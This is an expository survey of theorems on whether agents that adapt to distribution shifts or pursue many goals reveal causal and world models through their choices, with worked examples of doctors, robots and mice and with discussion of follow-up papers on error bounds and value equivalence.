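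The exceptions have measure zero because the method fails only if the probabilities and utilities exactly satisfy some nontrivial polynomial equation. In one kind of exception, a variable affects another's variance but not its mean, and expected utility depends only on the mean. The optimal policy then never responds to the first variable, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal that variable's effect.

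The policies also determine the effects of all interventions among the causes of utility. To predict the result of an intervention, the observer replaces the mechanisms of the variables it sets and multiplies the remaining conditional probabilities. For example, the observer can work out from the doctor's prescriptions that 50% of patients would have acidic stomachs if a random half drank coffee. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the theorem is about passive observations, and here the observer sees responses to interventions. Surprisingly, the responses of a single variable, the decision, are enough. The policies generally don't determine counterfactuals.

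They also prove the converse. Anyone who knows the causal model can find an optimal policy after any such shift, and for any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the resulting regret grows in proportion to ε. The doctor's choices of drug therefore contain enough information for a pharmacist to make a different decision, such as how many antacids to stock.

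### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents are rarely optimal, so suppose the doctor's regret is at most 0.05. She may then prescribe either drug when their cure rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, which happens when the probability of an acidic stomach is between 0.475 and 0.525. If she switches at α = 0.2, the observer knows only that 0.8p + 0.2 lies in this range, so p is between 0.344 and 0.406. If her regret is at most 0.025, the range for p is half as wide, from 0.359 to 0.391.

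Richens and Everitt prove that the same holds for the whole model. When the regret is small, the worst-case error in each probability grows linearly with it. The observer may also miss weak arrows. If coffee only raised the chance of acidity from 0.37 to 0.38, a doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 could ignore the effect. Richens and Everitt's procedure adds an arrow only when the possible ranges for two probabilities do not overlap, so it never adds a false one.

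A test of the method used 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, with a causal arrow between them in a random direction. The simulated agent picked a decision at random whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the inferred direction and probabilities increased with the regret bound, apparently less than proportionally.

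The simulation tests only the observer's method. The program calculated the agent's policies from the true model, so the results do not show that agents trained in the usual ways adapt this well.

### How much adaptation is needed?

These theorems are commonly summarized as showing that robust agents contain causal models, but a robust agent here has to do well under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including the hidden ones. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat that someone wires to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it makes a cold room colder. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer shifts to reveal less. If the hospital could change patients' acidity but not their coffee drinking, the doctor's choices would still give p = 0.375 but would reveal nothing about coffee.

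It also matters whether the agent needs new data to adapt. Suppose a doctor arrives at each altered ward knowing nothing, tries both drugs on many patients, and keeps the better one. She would end up with the same policies, so an observer could extract the same model. But she would have needed no causal knowledge in advance, because her trials supplied it. The theorems make no assumption about the data behind a policy, so they cover her too. They imply prior causal knowledge only for an agent that adapts without new data.

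The theorems limit what training can achieve for agents that adapt without new data. Suppose a program learns only from a survey of coffee drinking and acidity. If it could adapt to every shift, its policies would reveal the direction of the causal arrow, which the survey does not determine. Without further assumptions, therefore, no training method can guarantee such adaptation from the survey alone. A little data from the changed setting may be enough. For example, in a ward where everyone has to drink coffee, measuring acidity alone would show the direction, because acidity would change only if coffee affects it.

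The switch-point equation also requires knowing the doctor's utility. Suppose she values a cure by drug A twice as much as a cure by drug B, because B has unpleasant side effects. She then switches when the probability of an acidic stomach reaches 1/3, so a switch at α = 0.2 means that p is about 0.17 instead of 0.375. In this example, another experiment can distinguish her from a doctor who values both cures equally. The hospital sets everyone's acidity so that a share s of stomachs are acidic. The doctor who values both cures equally switches at s = 1/2, and the other at s = 1/3. But this works only if the doctor is close to optimal and believes what the hospital tells her. Without such assumptions, behaviour does not determine both the goal and the beliefs, as with the mouse.

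Finally, the theorems assume that the observer knows the exact policy under every mixture. In practice, an experiment may reveal only one action, drawn at random from the policy. In September 2026 Levine posed an open problem: how many such experiments does it take to recover the graph and the conditional probabilities to a given accuracy, and how does that number depend on the agent's regret? He suggests starting with two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the observed behaviour. Some uncertainty would remain after any number of experiments, like the range from 0.344 to 0.406 above.

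### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt's theorems apply to tasks such as classifying images, where the agent's decision does not affect what it is trying to classify. They do not cover tasks such as a robot moving objects, although Richens and Everitt expected that the theorems could be extended to these. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a method for optimal agents whose decisions do affect the environment.

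In their example, the decision D affects X, X may affect Y, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if D equals Y. (They write the utility as "D AND Y", but D = 1 would then always be at least as good as D = 0, and their calculations fit the version given here.) With X held at 0, the agent chooses D = 0. It switches to D = 1 when the experimenter forces Y to be 1 in 2/7 of cases. The two choices are equally good at that point, so (5/7)P(Y = 0) = 0.5, which means that Y is 0 with probability 0.7 when X is 0 and Y is not forced. With X held at 1, the same procedure gives a probability of 0.1 that Y is 0, so X affects Y.

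This method does not recover how D affects X, or the mechanism of any other variable that the decision affects directly. For a robot, these mechanisms include the immediate effects of its own movements. The observer also has to know in advance which variables the decision affects directly. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) applies the approach to sequences of decisions by an agent that sees only part of the state. It also gives conditions under which an observer can recover the full causal model from one robust agent. The observer can then use that model to derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

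### Is the model inside the agent?

Richens and Everitt call the policy of a robust agent "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because an observer can compute either one from the other. But as Levine points out, the theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. The doctor may be following a printed list of rules, under which she prescribes A if the hospital has made at least 20% of stomachs acidic and B otherwise, with similar rules for the other interventions. An observer could compute p = 0.375 from the list, but that number does not appear on it, and the doctor need not know that coffee affects acidity.

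A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or swap the two values. Twenty such variables have about a trillion combinations of these interventions, not counting mixtures. A causal model of the same variables needs at most 80 probabilities if each variable has at most two direct causes. An agent with limited memory that handled all these cases would probably use something like the model rather than a list, though the theorem does not prove this.

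Experiments on neural networks can provide more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data.

This kind of research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network uses and where in the network it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible sub-network, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly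 by themselves. Each of these had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its intermediate steps in the network. A match was perfect if altering the units always had the same effect on the output as altering the corresponding step. They tried two different algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total, in different parts of the network.

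The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the ambiguity, but only up to four tasks. Preferring simpler explanations did not single one out. The networks were tiny, and large language models may behave differently, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

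Even if a causal model matched an agent's internals perfectly, a different model might match them equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that this ambiguity may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control the network. It also does not affect the switch-point method, which uses only the agent's decisions.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is something that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does. Their theorem is much weaker than Richens and Everitt's result, although the title suggests a stronger one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many goals. According to that paper, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable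 as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model of the system. Richens and Everitt think the theorem shows even less, only that at least one optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state.

A deterministic policy can work while containing almost no information about its environment. For example, if leaving a heater on medium keeps a room at a steady temperature, the policy can be "always medium". Richens and Everitt exclude cases like this by requiring that the best policy depend on the environment and that the agent do well after every change.

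*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a modern version, in which an agent is a good regulator of an environment if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them in a roughly Bayesian way. The theorem does not guarantee that this interpretation is unique, and the environment in it does not have to be the real one. For example, a heater left on medium could keep many different rooms steady, and an observer could interpret it as having beliefs about any of them.

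### Selection theorems

Richens and Everitt's theorem is a selection theorem. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that such theorems are meant to show that agents selected by some criterion must have some property, such as a world model. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves several selection theorems that require low regret only on average over a set of tests, so they can still apply to an agent that fails badly on a few. They also allow the agent to act randomly and to see only part of the state.

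In Nayebi's basic test, the agent bets on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose the event has probability 0.8. An agent that always bets on it succeeds 80% of the time, while one that bets against it a fifth of the time succeeds 68% of the time. Nayebi measures regret as a share of the best possible success rate, so the second agent's regret is 15%. Any agent with a regret of at most 15% on this test must bet on the event at least four times in five.

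Bets like these show only whether the agent should expect an event to be more likely than not. The best bet is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect choices on every such bet do not, in general, determine the probabilities. They can be estimated from another switch point, by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An optimal agent switches to the lottery when the chance of winning it exceeds the probability of the event. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error in the estimated probabilities is at most 0.05.

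Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns the agent's memory. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed drawer. In one history it has seen someone put a key inside, and the chance that the key is there is 0.9. In another it has seen someone take the key out, and the chance is 0.1. If its memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret is 44% whatever it bets. An agent with average regret below 44% must therefore have different memory states for the two histories.

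This is a conclusion about the agent's internals, which the switch-point method cannot provide. But it does not show that the agent has a model, because an agent that stored a full video recording of the past could also distinguish the two histories. Nayebi proves that two agents with almost no regret on the same tests must have equivalent memories, up to a relabelling of the states, if neither memory makes distinctions that the tests do not require. A video recording would not meet this condition.

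## Does an agent that can pursue many goals reveal its environment's dynamics?

A robot that earns a reward for getting a block into a goal region will push the block whether a push succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.6, so its choice to push does not identify the probability. But if the robot were good at pursuing any goal we set, we could see whether it chooses a goal that is easier when pushes usually succeed or one that is easier when they usually fail. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt prove that the choices of such an agent determine every transition probability in its environment to within a bounded error. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorems were about agents that adapt to shifts in their environment, whereas here only the goals change.

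### Goals and competence

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, though it may need many tries. The robot, for example, can always put the block back where it started.

The simplest goals require a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n such sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has depth n. A composite goal is a list of sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The composite goal's depth is that of its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot could deal with a faulty machine either by carrying out a series of repair steps or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

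The theorem assumes that, for every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. δ therefore limits the agent's regret as a fraction of that maximum. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses its actions at random.

### A choice between two incompatible goals

To find the probability p that a push succeeds, we ask the robot to do one of two things:

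- flash a green light, then push the block ten times from its starting position, with at most k successes
- flash a red light, then push the block ten times from its starting position, with more than k successes

The robot cannot do both, and it has to choose a light before its first push, so it cannot experiment beforehand. It has no deadline and can always put the block back, so it can be sure of completing all ten attempts. Nothing it does after the flash can improve its chances. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the better light is the one that corresponds to the more likely outcome. For p = 0.6, the probabilities are as follows.

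| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Red |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | Red |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Green |

As we raise k from 0 to 10, an optimal robot switches from red to green at k = 6. The switch comes at the first k for which "at most k" has a probability of at least one half, which is the median of the distribution. The median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its mean, which is 10p here. Dividing the switch point by the 10 attempts therefore gives an estimate of 0.6 for p, with an error of at most 0.1.

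If p were 0.9, the robot would switch at k = 9, so these goals distinguish two environments that the original reward could not. Ten attempts give only a coarse estimate of p, because any value between about 0.55 and 0.65 gives a switch at 6, but more attempts narrow the range.

An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely outcome as long as that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. That condition holds at k = 5 and k = 6 but not at k = 4 or k = 7. The switch could therefore come at k = 5, 6 or 7, and the estimate could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

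We can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. If the agent is optimal, we don't need to try every k, because we can find the switch by repeatedly halving the range. With 50 attempts, this takes six questions.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the block from the starting position and one for the required result. The flash adds one more, so m attempts correspond to a depth of n = 2m + 1. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the theorem states that

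|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the bound is about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. By the property of the median, an optimal agent's error is at most 1/50, or 0.02, so the bound is loose in that case. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

For any fixed δ below 1, the bound goes to zero as the depth grows. Even an agent that succeeds one hundredth as often as the best policy would reveal p = 0.5 to within 0.07, but only if it kept up that performance to a depth of 10,001.

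Rare transitions are harder to recover. If a push breaks the block with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045 for an optimal agent, more than four times the probability itself. The most likely result of 50 pushes, by far, is no breakages, so an agent that thought breakage was impossible would make the same choices as one that knew the true probability. An agent can therefore be competent up to a limited depth without knowing about rare events.

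Richens and his co-authors present the theorem as a reply to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal one. *General agents contain world models* concludes that no agent can become general without learning a world model, however it is trained. This follows if "general" means competent at deep goals from the first action, and if "learning a model" means having a policy from which an observer could compute one. The probabilities need not appear anywhere inside the agent, as with the doctor's printed list of rules. The theorem also does not rule out an agent that starts out ignorant and learns during a task, although such an agent would do badly on these goals because they require a commitment at the start.

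### Goals for the next step only

If the agent is competent only at goals it must achieve at the next step, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Such a goal is a set of acceptable next states, and the best action is the one most likely to lead to that set. Suppose the robot can push the block or nudge it, and chooses to push. Its choice shows that a push is at least as likely to succeed as a nudge, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.2.

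All actions could also have the same effects, in which case every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. So for any behaviour and any value of p between 0 and 1, some environment has that value and makes that behaviour optimal. Therefore, no method of analysis can narrow the range of p from behaviour alone.

The observer does learn how the actions compare, which is useful if one of the probabilities is already known. If a nudge is known to succeed with probability 0.8, the choice to push shows that p is at least 0.8. Nayebi's lotteries with known odds use this kind of comparison. With the ten-attempt goals, the observer needs no known probability because both options depend on p, in different ways.

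### Simpler goals, random choices and hidden states

The composite goals in the proof are enormous when written out in full. Fifty pushes can succeed and fail in about 10¹⁵ orders, and the goal lists each one as a separate sequence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, where one option is a run of successes and the other is a run of failures.

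For p = 0.6, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.0102, of ten successes in a row 0.0060, and of six failures in a row 0.0041. An optimal robot would therefore attempt five failures rather than ten successes, and ten successes rather than six failures. The first choice implies that (1 − p)⁵ is at least p¹⁰, and the second that p¹⁰ is at least (1 − p)⁶, so p must lie between 0.59 and 0.62. With longer runs, the error shrinks at least as fast as log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

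Cifuentes also extends the original method to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. These either-or goals require that limit because a robot that tosses a coin to pick a light succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment's dynamics. Below the limit, the robot must usually flash the better light when one outcome is much more likely than the other, so the observer looks for the k at which its usual choice changes. The guarantee is weaker than for agents that never randomise. For p = 0.5, a depth of 101 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

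The result still holds even if the agent cannot see the state. With no deadline, a blind robot that moves at random will eventually push the block ten times from its starting position, and its chance of at most k successes is the same as before. It only has to get the colour of the light right. Cifuentes notes that the goals are about the true state of the world, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals were about the robot's own observations, and it always observed the same thing, it would not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if speed were rewarded, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

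The proof uses little of an agent's competence, as the case of the blind robot shows. The goals amount to questions about which of two events is more likely, and the agent answers with its first action. The theorem does not show that an agent's skill at more ordinary tasks, such as tidying a table, reveals as much about its environment's dynamics.

### Tests on simulated agents

The experiments in *General agents contain world models* used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. Each agent built a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used it to plan for whatever goal it received. The recovery algorithm compared runs of successes with runs of failures, using only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities across ten agents for each amount of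 training.

| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For scale, the possible results of an action have an average probability of at least 0.2. Deeper goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 100. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models, which improved with more training.

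The agents did not meet the theorem's competence condition, because at every depth and level of training they failed completely on some goals (δ = 1). The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing, but the algorithm still worked because the agents' average regret was low. Training increased the depth at which the agents could keep their average regret to 0.04, and the algorithm's error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth.

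Nayebi later proved that if the average regret over all transitions and all values of k is small, the average error is at most the sum of two main terms. One shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The other is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink with more attempts. The error for a particular transition can still be large when the average error is low.

The experiments show that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices alone, at least in a small environment. They do not test whether agents trained without a model learn one, because these agents had a model from the start.

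### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that failures of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a robot achieves some goal 90% as often as the best policy would. If a new goal requires it to do the same thing seven times, returning to its starting point in between, it will succeed 0.9⁷, or 48%, as often as the best policy. With 44 repetitions, the figure falls below 1%. Enough repetitions will violate any δ below 1.

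The result applies to imperfect agents that do not randomise and whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. The proof also assumes that the agent performs each repetition of a goal just as it performs that goal alone. The result is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance. But it means that such an agent cannot reveal ever more accurate probabilities by staying within the same δ at ever greater depths.

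Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only on goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition. A robot may be hopeless with doors and still reveal what happens when it pushes a block. They also change the question, asking the robot to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in m attempts. Exactly r is the better choice when p is below (r + 1)/(m + 1), so the questions compare p with evenly spaced marks on a ruler. For p = 0.6 and ten attempts, an optimal robot's choices put p between 6/11 and 7/11, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.59. If δ is less than one half, the error is at most

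1 / [2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the new bound gives 0.01 if δ = 0 and 0.044 if δ = 0.1, compared with 0.071 and 0.075 from the original bound. But the new bound's second term does not shrink as the number of attempts grows, so with δ = 0.1 the original bound is smaller beyond a depth of about 500.

In simulations with n = 100 and δ = 0.01, Lu and colleagues report that the original bound exceeded the actual average error by 0.053, while their own bound exceeded it by only 0.0035. This comparison seems to exaggerate the difference, because the original bound cannot exceed 0.0503 with 100 attempts. They appear to have counted n as attempts in their own formula but as depth in the original one, which makes the original bound about 1.4 times too large.

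A more serious limitation is that the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability p as an input. It works out the range of p that the agent's choices imply, allowing for δ, and certifies the transition if the true p lies in that range. Certified estimates are accurate because the algorithm has checked them against the true value, so it can't be used to discover unknown dynamics. Lu and colleagues intend it as an audit of which parts of the environment an agent understands, to be run in a simulator or wherever good measurements exist.

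The test was selective when used to audit simulated agents that had learned from 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states. At n = 100, 7% of the tested transitions passed with δ = 0.01 and 40% with δ = 0.15. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when both were at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch a pen and write on paper at transitions that had failed the test. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of tasks.

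Lu and colleagues also argue that an observer who sees only the policy needs the outside check. Suppose pushes succeed with probability 0.6, but the robot wrongly believes the probability is 0.9. Given the original choice between at most eight successes in ten and more than eight, it flashes red, which has a 5% chance of success, instead of green, which has a 95% chance. An observer who assumes that the robot is competent will find a switch at k = 9 and conclude that p is 0.9. The observer cannot detect the mistake from the robot's choices, because they would be optimal if p were 0.9.

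Their theorem states that whenever an agent does badly on a set of goals, some false model makes it look competent on all of them, and that this model must be wrong about at least one transition by an amount of order 1/n. The proof of the second part assumes that such a model exists, but some failures, such as flashing red when the only goal is to flash green, are failures under every model. The example of the mistaken robot still shows that a policy alone cannot confirm that an agent is competent in the real environment, so this has to be assumed.

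The estimate of 0.9 is still informative about the robot. *General agents contain world models* points out that if we assume only that an agent does well according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, with the same error bound. This way of learning an agent's beliefs requires weaker assumptions than Savage's theorem, since the agent need not rank every possible act or be perfectly consistent. It works because the observer sets the goals and therefore knows them, unlike in the mouse example, where the goal was unknown.

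### What transition probabilities leave open

A complete and correct table of transition probabilities gives the effect of each action on the next state, which is a kind of causal knowledge. But the table generally does not determine counterfactuals. Nayebi proves this with the same pair of models as in the example of the hidden coin and the medical treatment.

The table can also fail to determine how the parts of a state affect one another. Suppose a robot can influence a lamp and a fan only by pressing a button. After each press, both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, only the lamp is on 10% of the time, and only the fan is on 10% of the time. As with exercise and sleep, either could be the cause. The button may set the lamp, which then affects the fan, or it may set the fan, which then affects the lamp.

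The robot does not need to know which is true, because the four probabilities are enough to plan for any goal involving the lamp and the fan. Even perfect performance on every such goal would therefore not reveal the direction of the arrow. But if someone jams the lamp on, the fan will come on after 80% of presses in the first case and 50% in the second. A robot that responds optimally to that change without new data has to know the direction. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

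The ambiguity depends on what the robot can do. If it could also switch the lamp on directly, the effect on the fan would be a transition probability, and the robot's choices between goals would reveal whether that probability was 0.8 or 0.5.

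## Do optimal actions reveal as much as numerical values?

Suppose a robot in a maze earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, where the run ends. Its moves never fail, and the discount factor is γ. If we count rewards on arrival, a move to a square d steps from the goal is worth γᵈ, so with γ = 0.8 a move to a square three steps away is worth 0.51. An observer who knows that a move is worth 0.51 can infer that it leads to a square three steps from the goal, but not which one if the maze has two such squares. An observer who knows only the robot's best moves learns even less, because those moves show only which directions bring it closer to the goal.

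*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain value equivalence, where different dynamics give the same values. A second goal helps the observer tell the dynamics apart if the two squares are at different distances from it. What an observer can learn therefore depends on whether they see the agent's values or only its actions, and on which rewards they see it pursue. In the results below, the observer knows the rewards and the discount factor, and wants to find the transition probabilities.

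### One optimal policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that a single optimal policy gives an observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. The policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state, and the reward can be any non-constant function of the state. The agent may maximise the discounted sum of rewards, the total reward over a fixed period or the long-run average reward.

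The proof relies on a symmetry between actions. If policy A is best in an environment, then swapping the effects of A's and B's actions in every state where they differ makes policy B best. This swap pairs each environment where A is best with one where B is best, and it preserves volume, so each of the mⁿ policies is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Ties have measure zero, so each share is 1/mⁿ. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of their original volume, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

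The calculation assumes that the observer starts with no reason to expect the actions to have different effects. An observer who already knew which action was best in each state would learn nothing from the policy. No other starting assumption could make the policy more informative than this one does, because mⁿ policies can distinguish at most mⁿ cases.

For the mouse with two rooms and two levers, the policy provides 2 bits of information. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it provides about 46 bits, while the transition table has 1,900 free probabilities. These bits measure what an observer can infer, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what the agent represents internally. They leave nearly optimal policies to future work.

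### The same choices for every reward

The observer can learn more by watching the agent pursue many rewards. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks what remains unknown when the observer has seen the optimal actions for every possible reward function r(s, a) of the state and action.

Suppose the levers in the mouse's box have become unreliable, and the mouse always maximises whatever reward an experimenter sets, with γ = 0.8. The table gives, for two boxes, the chance that the mouse will be in the warm room a minute later.

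| Current room and lever | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Warm room, red | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Warm room, blue | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cold room, red | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cold room, blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |

No reward of the form r(s, a) makes the mouse behave differently in the two boxes. For example, if it earns 1 for each minute that it starts in the warm room, then in both boxes it should press blue in the warm room and red in the cold one. If we add a bonus for pressing red in the warm room, we can work out how large the bonus has to be before the mouse changes levers.

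Let D be how much more starting a minute in the warm room is worth than starting it in the cold one. In the first box, D = 1 + 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.40) × D, which gives D = 1.39. Pressing red in the warm room lowers the chance of staying there by 0.45, so the mouse loses 0.8 × 0.45 × 1.39 = 0.50. In the second box, D is only 1.25, but pressing red lowers the chance by 0.50, so the mouse loses 0.8 × 0.50 × 1.25 = 0.50. The larger effect of the levers in the second box is offset by the smaller D, so the mouse switches to red at the same bonus in both boxes.

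Batra proves when this happens in general. Let P(s, a) be the row of probabilities of the next states after action a in state s, and P′(s, a) the corresponding row in a second environment. The two environments have the same optimal actions for every reward r(s, a) exactly when

P′(s, a) = [P(s, a) + (1/γ) × (row s of L − I)] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each add up to 1. Here I is the identity matrix, and the same L must work for every state and action. For the two boxes, with the warm room first,

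```
L =  1.1  −0.1
     0.2   0.8
```

For the red lever in the warm room, P(s, a) is (0.30, 0.70). The first row of L − I is (0.1, −0.1), and dividing it by 0.8 gives (0.125, −0.125). Adding this to P(s, a) gives (0.425, 0.575), and multiplying the sum by L⁻¹ gives (0.25, 0.75), as in the table. L also converts the first box's values into the second's. Starting a minute in the warm room is worth 3.61 in the first box and 3.75 in the second, and starting one in the cold room is worth 2.22 in the first and 2.50 in the second.

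### Why one matrix is enough

The proof starts with a reward that makes every action equally good. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and set

r(s, a) = v(s) − γP(s, a)v,

where P(s, a)v is the average of v over the next states. An action that leads to better states then earns less immediately, by exactly the right amount, so every action in state s has a total value of v(s).

If the second environment has the same optimal actions, every action must also be equally good there, though the states may have different values w. Every policy is then optimal in both environments. For a policy π with transition matrices Pπ and P′π, the values and rewards must satisfy

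(I − γP′π)w = (I − γPπ)v,

because each side equals the rewards that π collects. Solving this for any one policy gives w = Lv, where L = (I − γP′π)⁻¹(I − γPπ). The values w are the same for every policy, so L is too. Reading the equation one row at a time gives the formula for P′(s, a). The rows of L add up to 1 because a constant reward is worth the same in any environment.

For the converse, the formula implies that

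r(s, a) + γP′(s, a)Lv − (Lv)(s) = r(s, a) + γP(s, a)v − v(s).

Each side is the advantage of an action, the gain or loss from taking it once and then returning to the policy whose values appear in the equation. Since the advantages are equal, the optimal actions are the same. This also means that an observer who sees the optimal actions for every reward can determine how much better the best action is, even though each observation shows only which action is best. In the example, the switch at a bonus of 0.5 reveals how much the agent loses by pressing red. Batra shows that the observer does not need to see exact ties, because rewards with a single best action in every state give the same information.

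The equation also applies to softmax agents, so a softmax mouse would press each lever as often in one box as in the other, whatever the reward r(s, a).

An n × n matrix whose rows add up to 1 has n(n − 1) free entries. If every transition has a positive probability, any such matrix L close enough to I gives another valid environment, so the undetermined family has n(n − 1) dimensions. A full transition table with m actions in each state has mn(n − 1) dimensions, so the undetermined share is 1/m, which shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. For the boxes, two of the four dimensions remain undetermined. Among other things, the choices do determine the ratio between the levers' effects in the two rooms, which is 5/3 in both boxes (0.45/0.27 in the first and 0.50/0.30 in the second).

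This result assumes perfect data. Batra leaves open how much a finite set of rewards would reveal and how close two environments must be if their optimal actions agree only approximately.

### Rewards on rooms and bets on the next room

An experimenter who can only reward the rooms learns less. A mouse that prefers the warm room should always press the lever that is more likely to lead there, and one that prefers the cold room should press the other, however strong the preference. The experimenter therefore learns the same 2 bits from every such reward, namely which lever is more likely to lead to the warm room from each room. In general, Batra proves that rewards on states fail to distinguish two environments exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of rewards in both. A computer can check this condition, but nobody has found an explicit formula for the whole family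 of environments that these rewards fail to distinguish.

Optimal actions reveal much more when rewards take the form r(s, a, s′), which also depends on the next state s′. Suppose the mouse now wins 8 if pressing red in the warm room leaves it there and loses 3 if it ends up in the cold room, and nothing else earns a reward. Pressing red in the warm room then earns an average of 0.30 × 8 − 0.70 × 3 = 0.3 in the first box and 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 3 = −0.25 in the second, so an optimal mouse presses red there only in the first box.

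For any two different rows of transition probabilities, some bet is favourable under one and unfavourable under the other. The optimal actions for all such bets therefore determine the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. In a state with only one action, the agent cannot refuse a bet, so its optimal actions can leave that state's transition probabilities undetermined. This is possible only if rewarding visits to the state never changes the best action anywhere. As long as some state offers a choice, the environments that meet this condition have measure zero.

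### What sequential goals add

Batra's ambiguity is consistent with the theorem that an agent competent at sequential goals reveals every transition probability, because the two results concern different goals. A reward r(s, a) does not depend on the next state, so a transition probability affects the mouse's choice only through the future value of the rooms. A larger effect of the levers can then offset a smaller difference between the rooms. This offset is not possible when a robot has to choose between two goals, at most k successes in ten pushes or more than k, because the chance of each outcome depends directly on the probability that a push succeeds. The value of the mouse's bet likewise depends on where the red lever leads.

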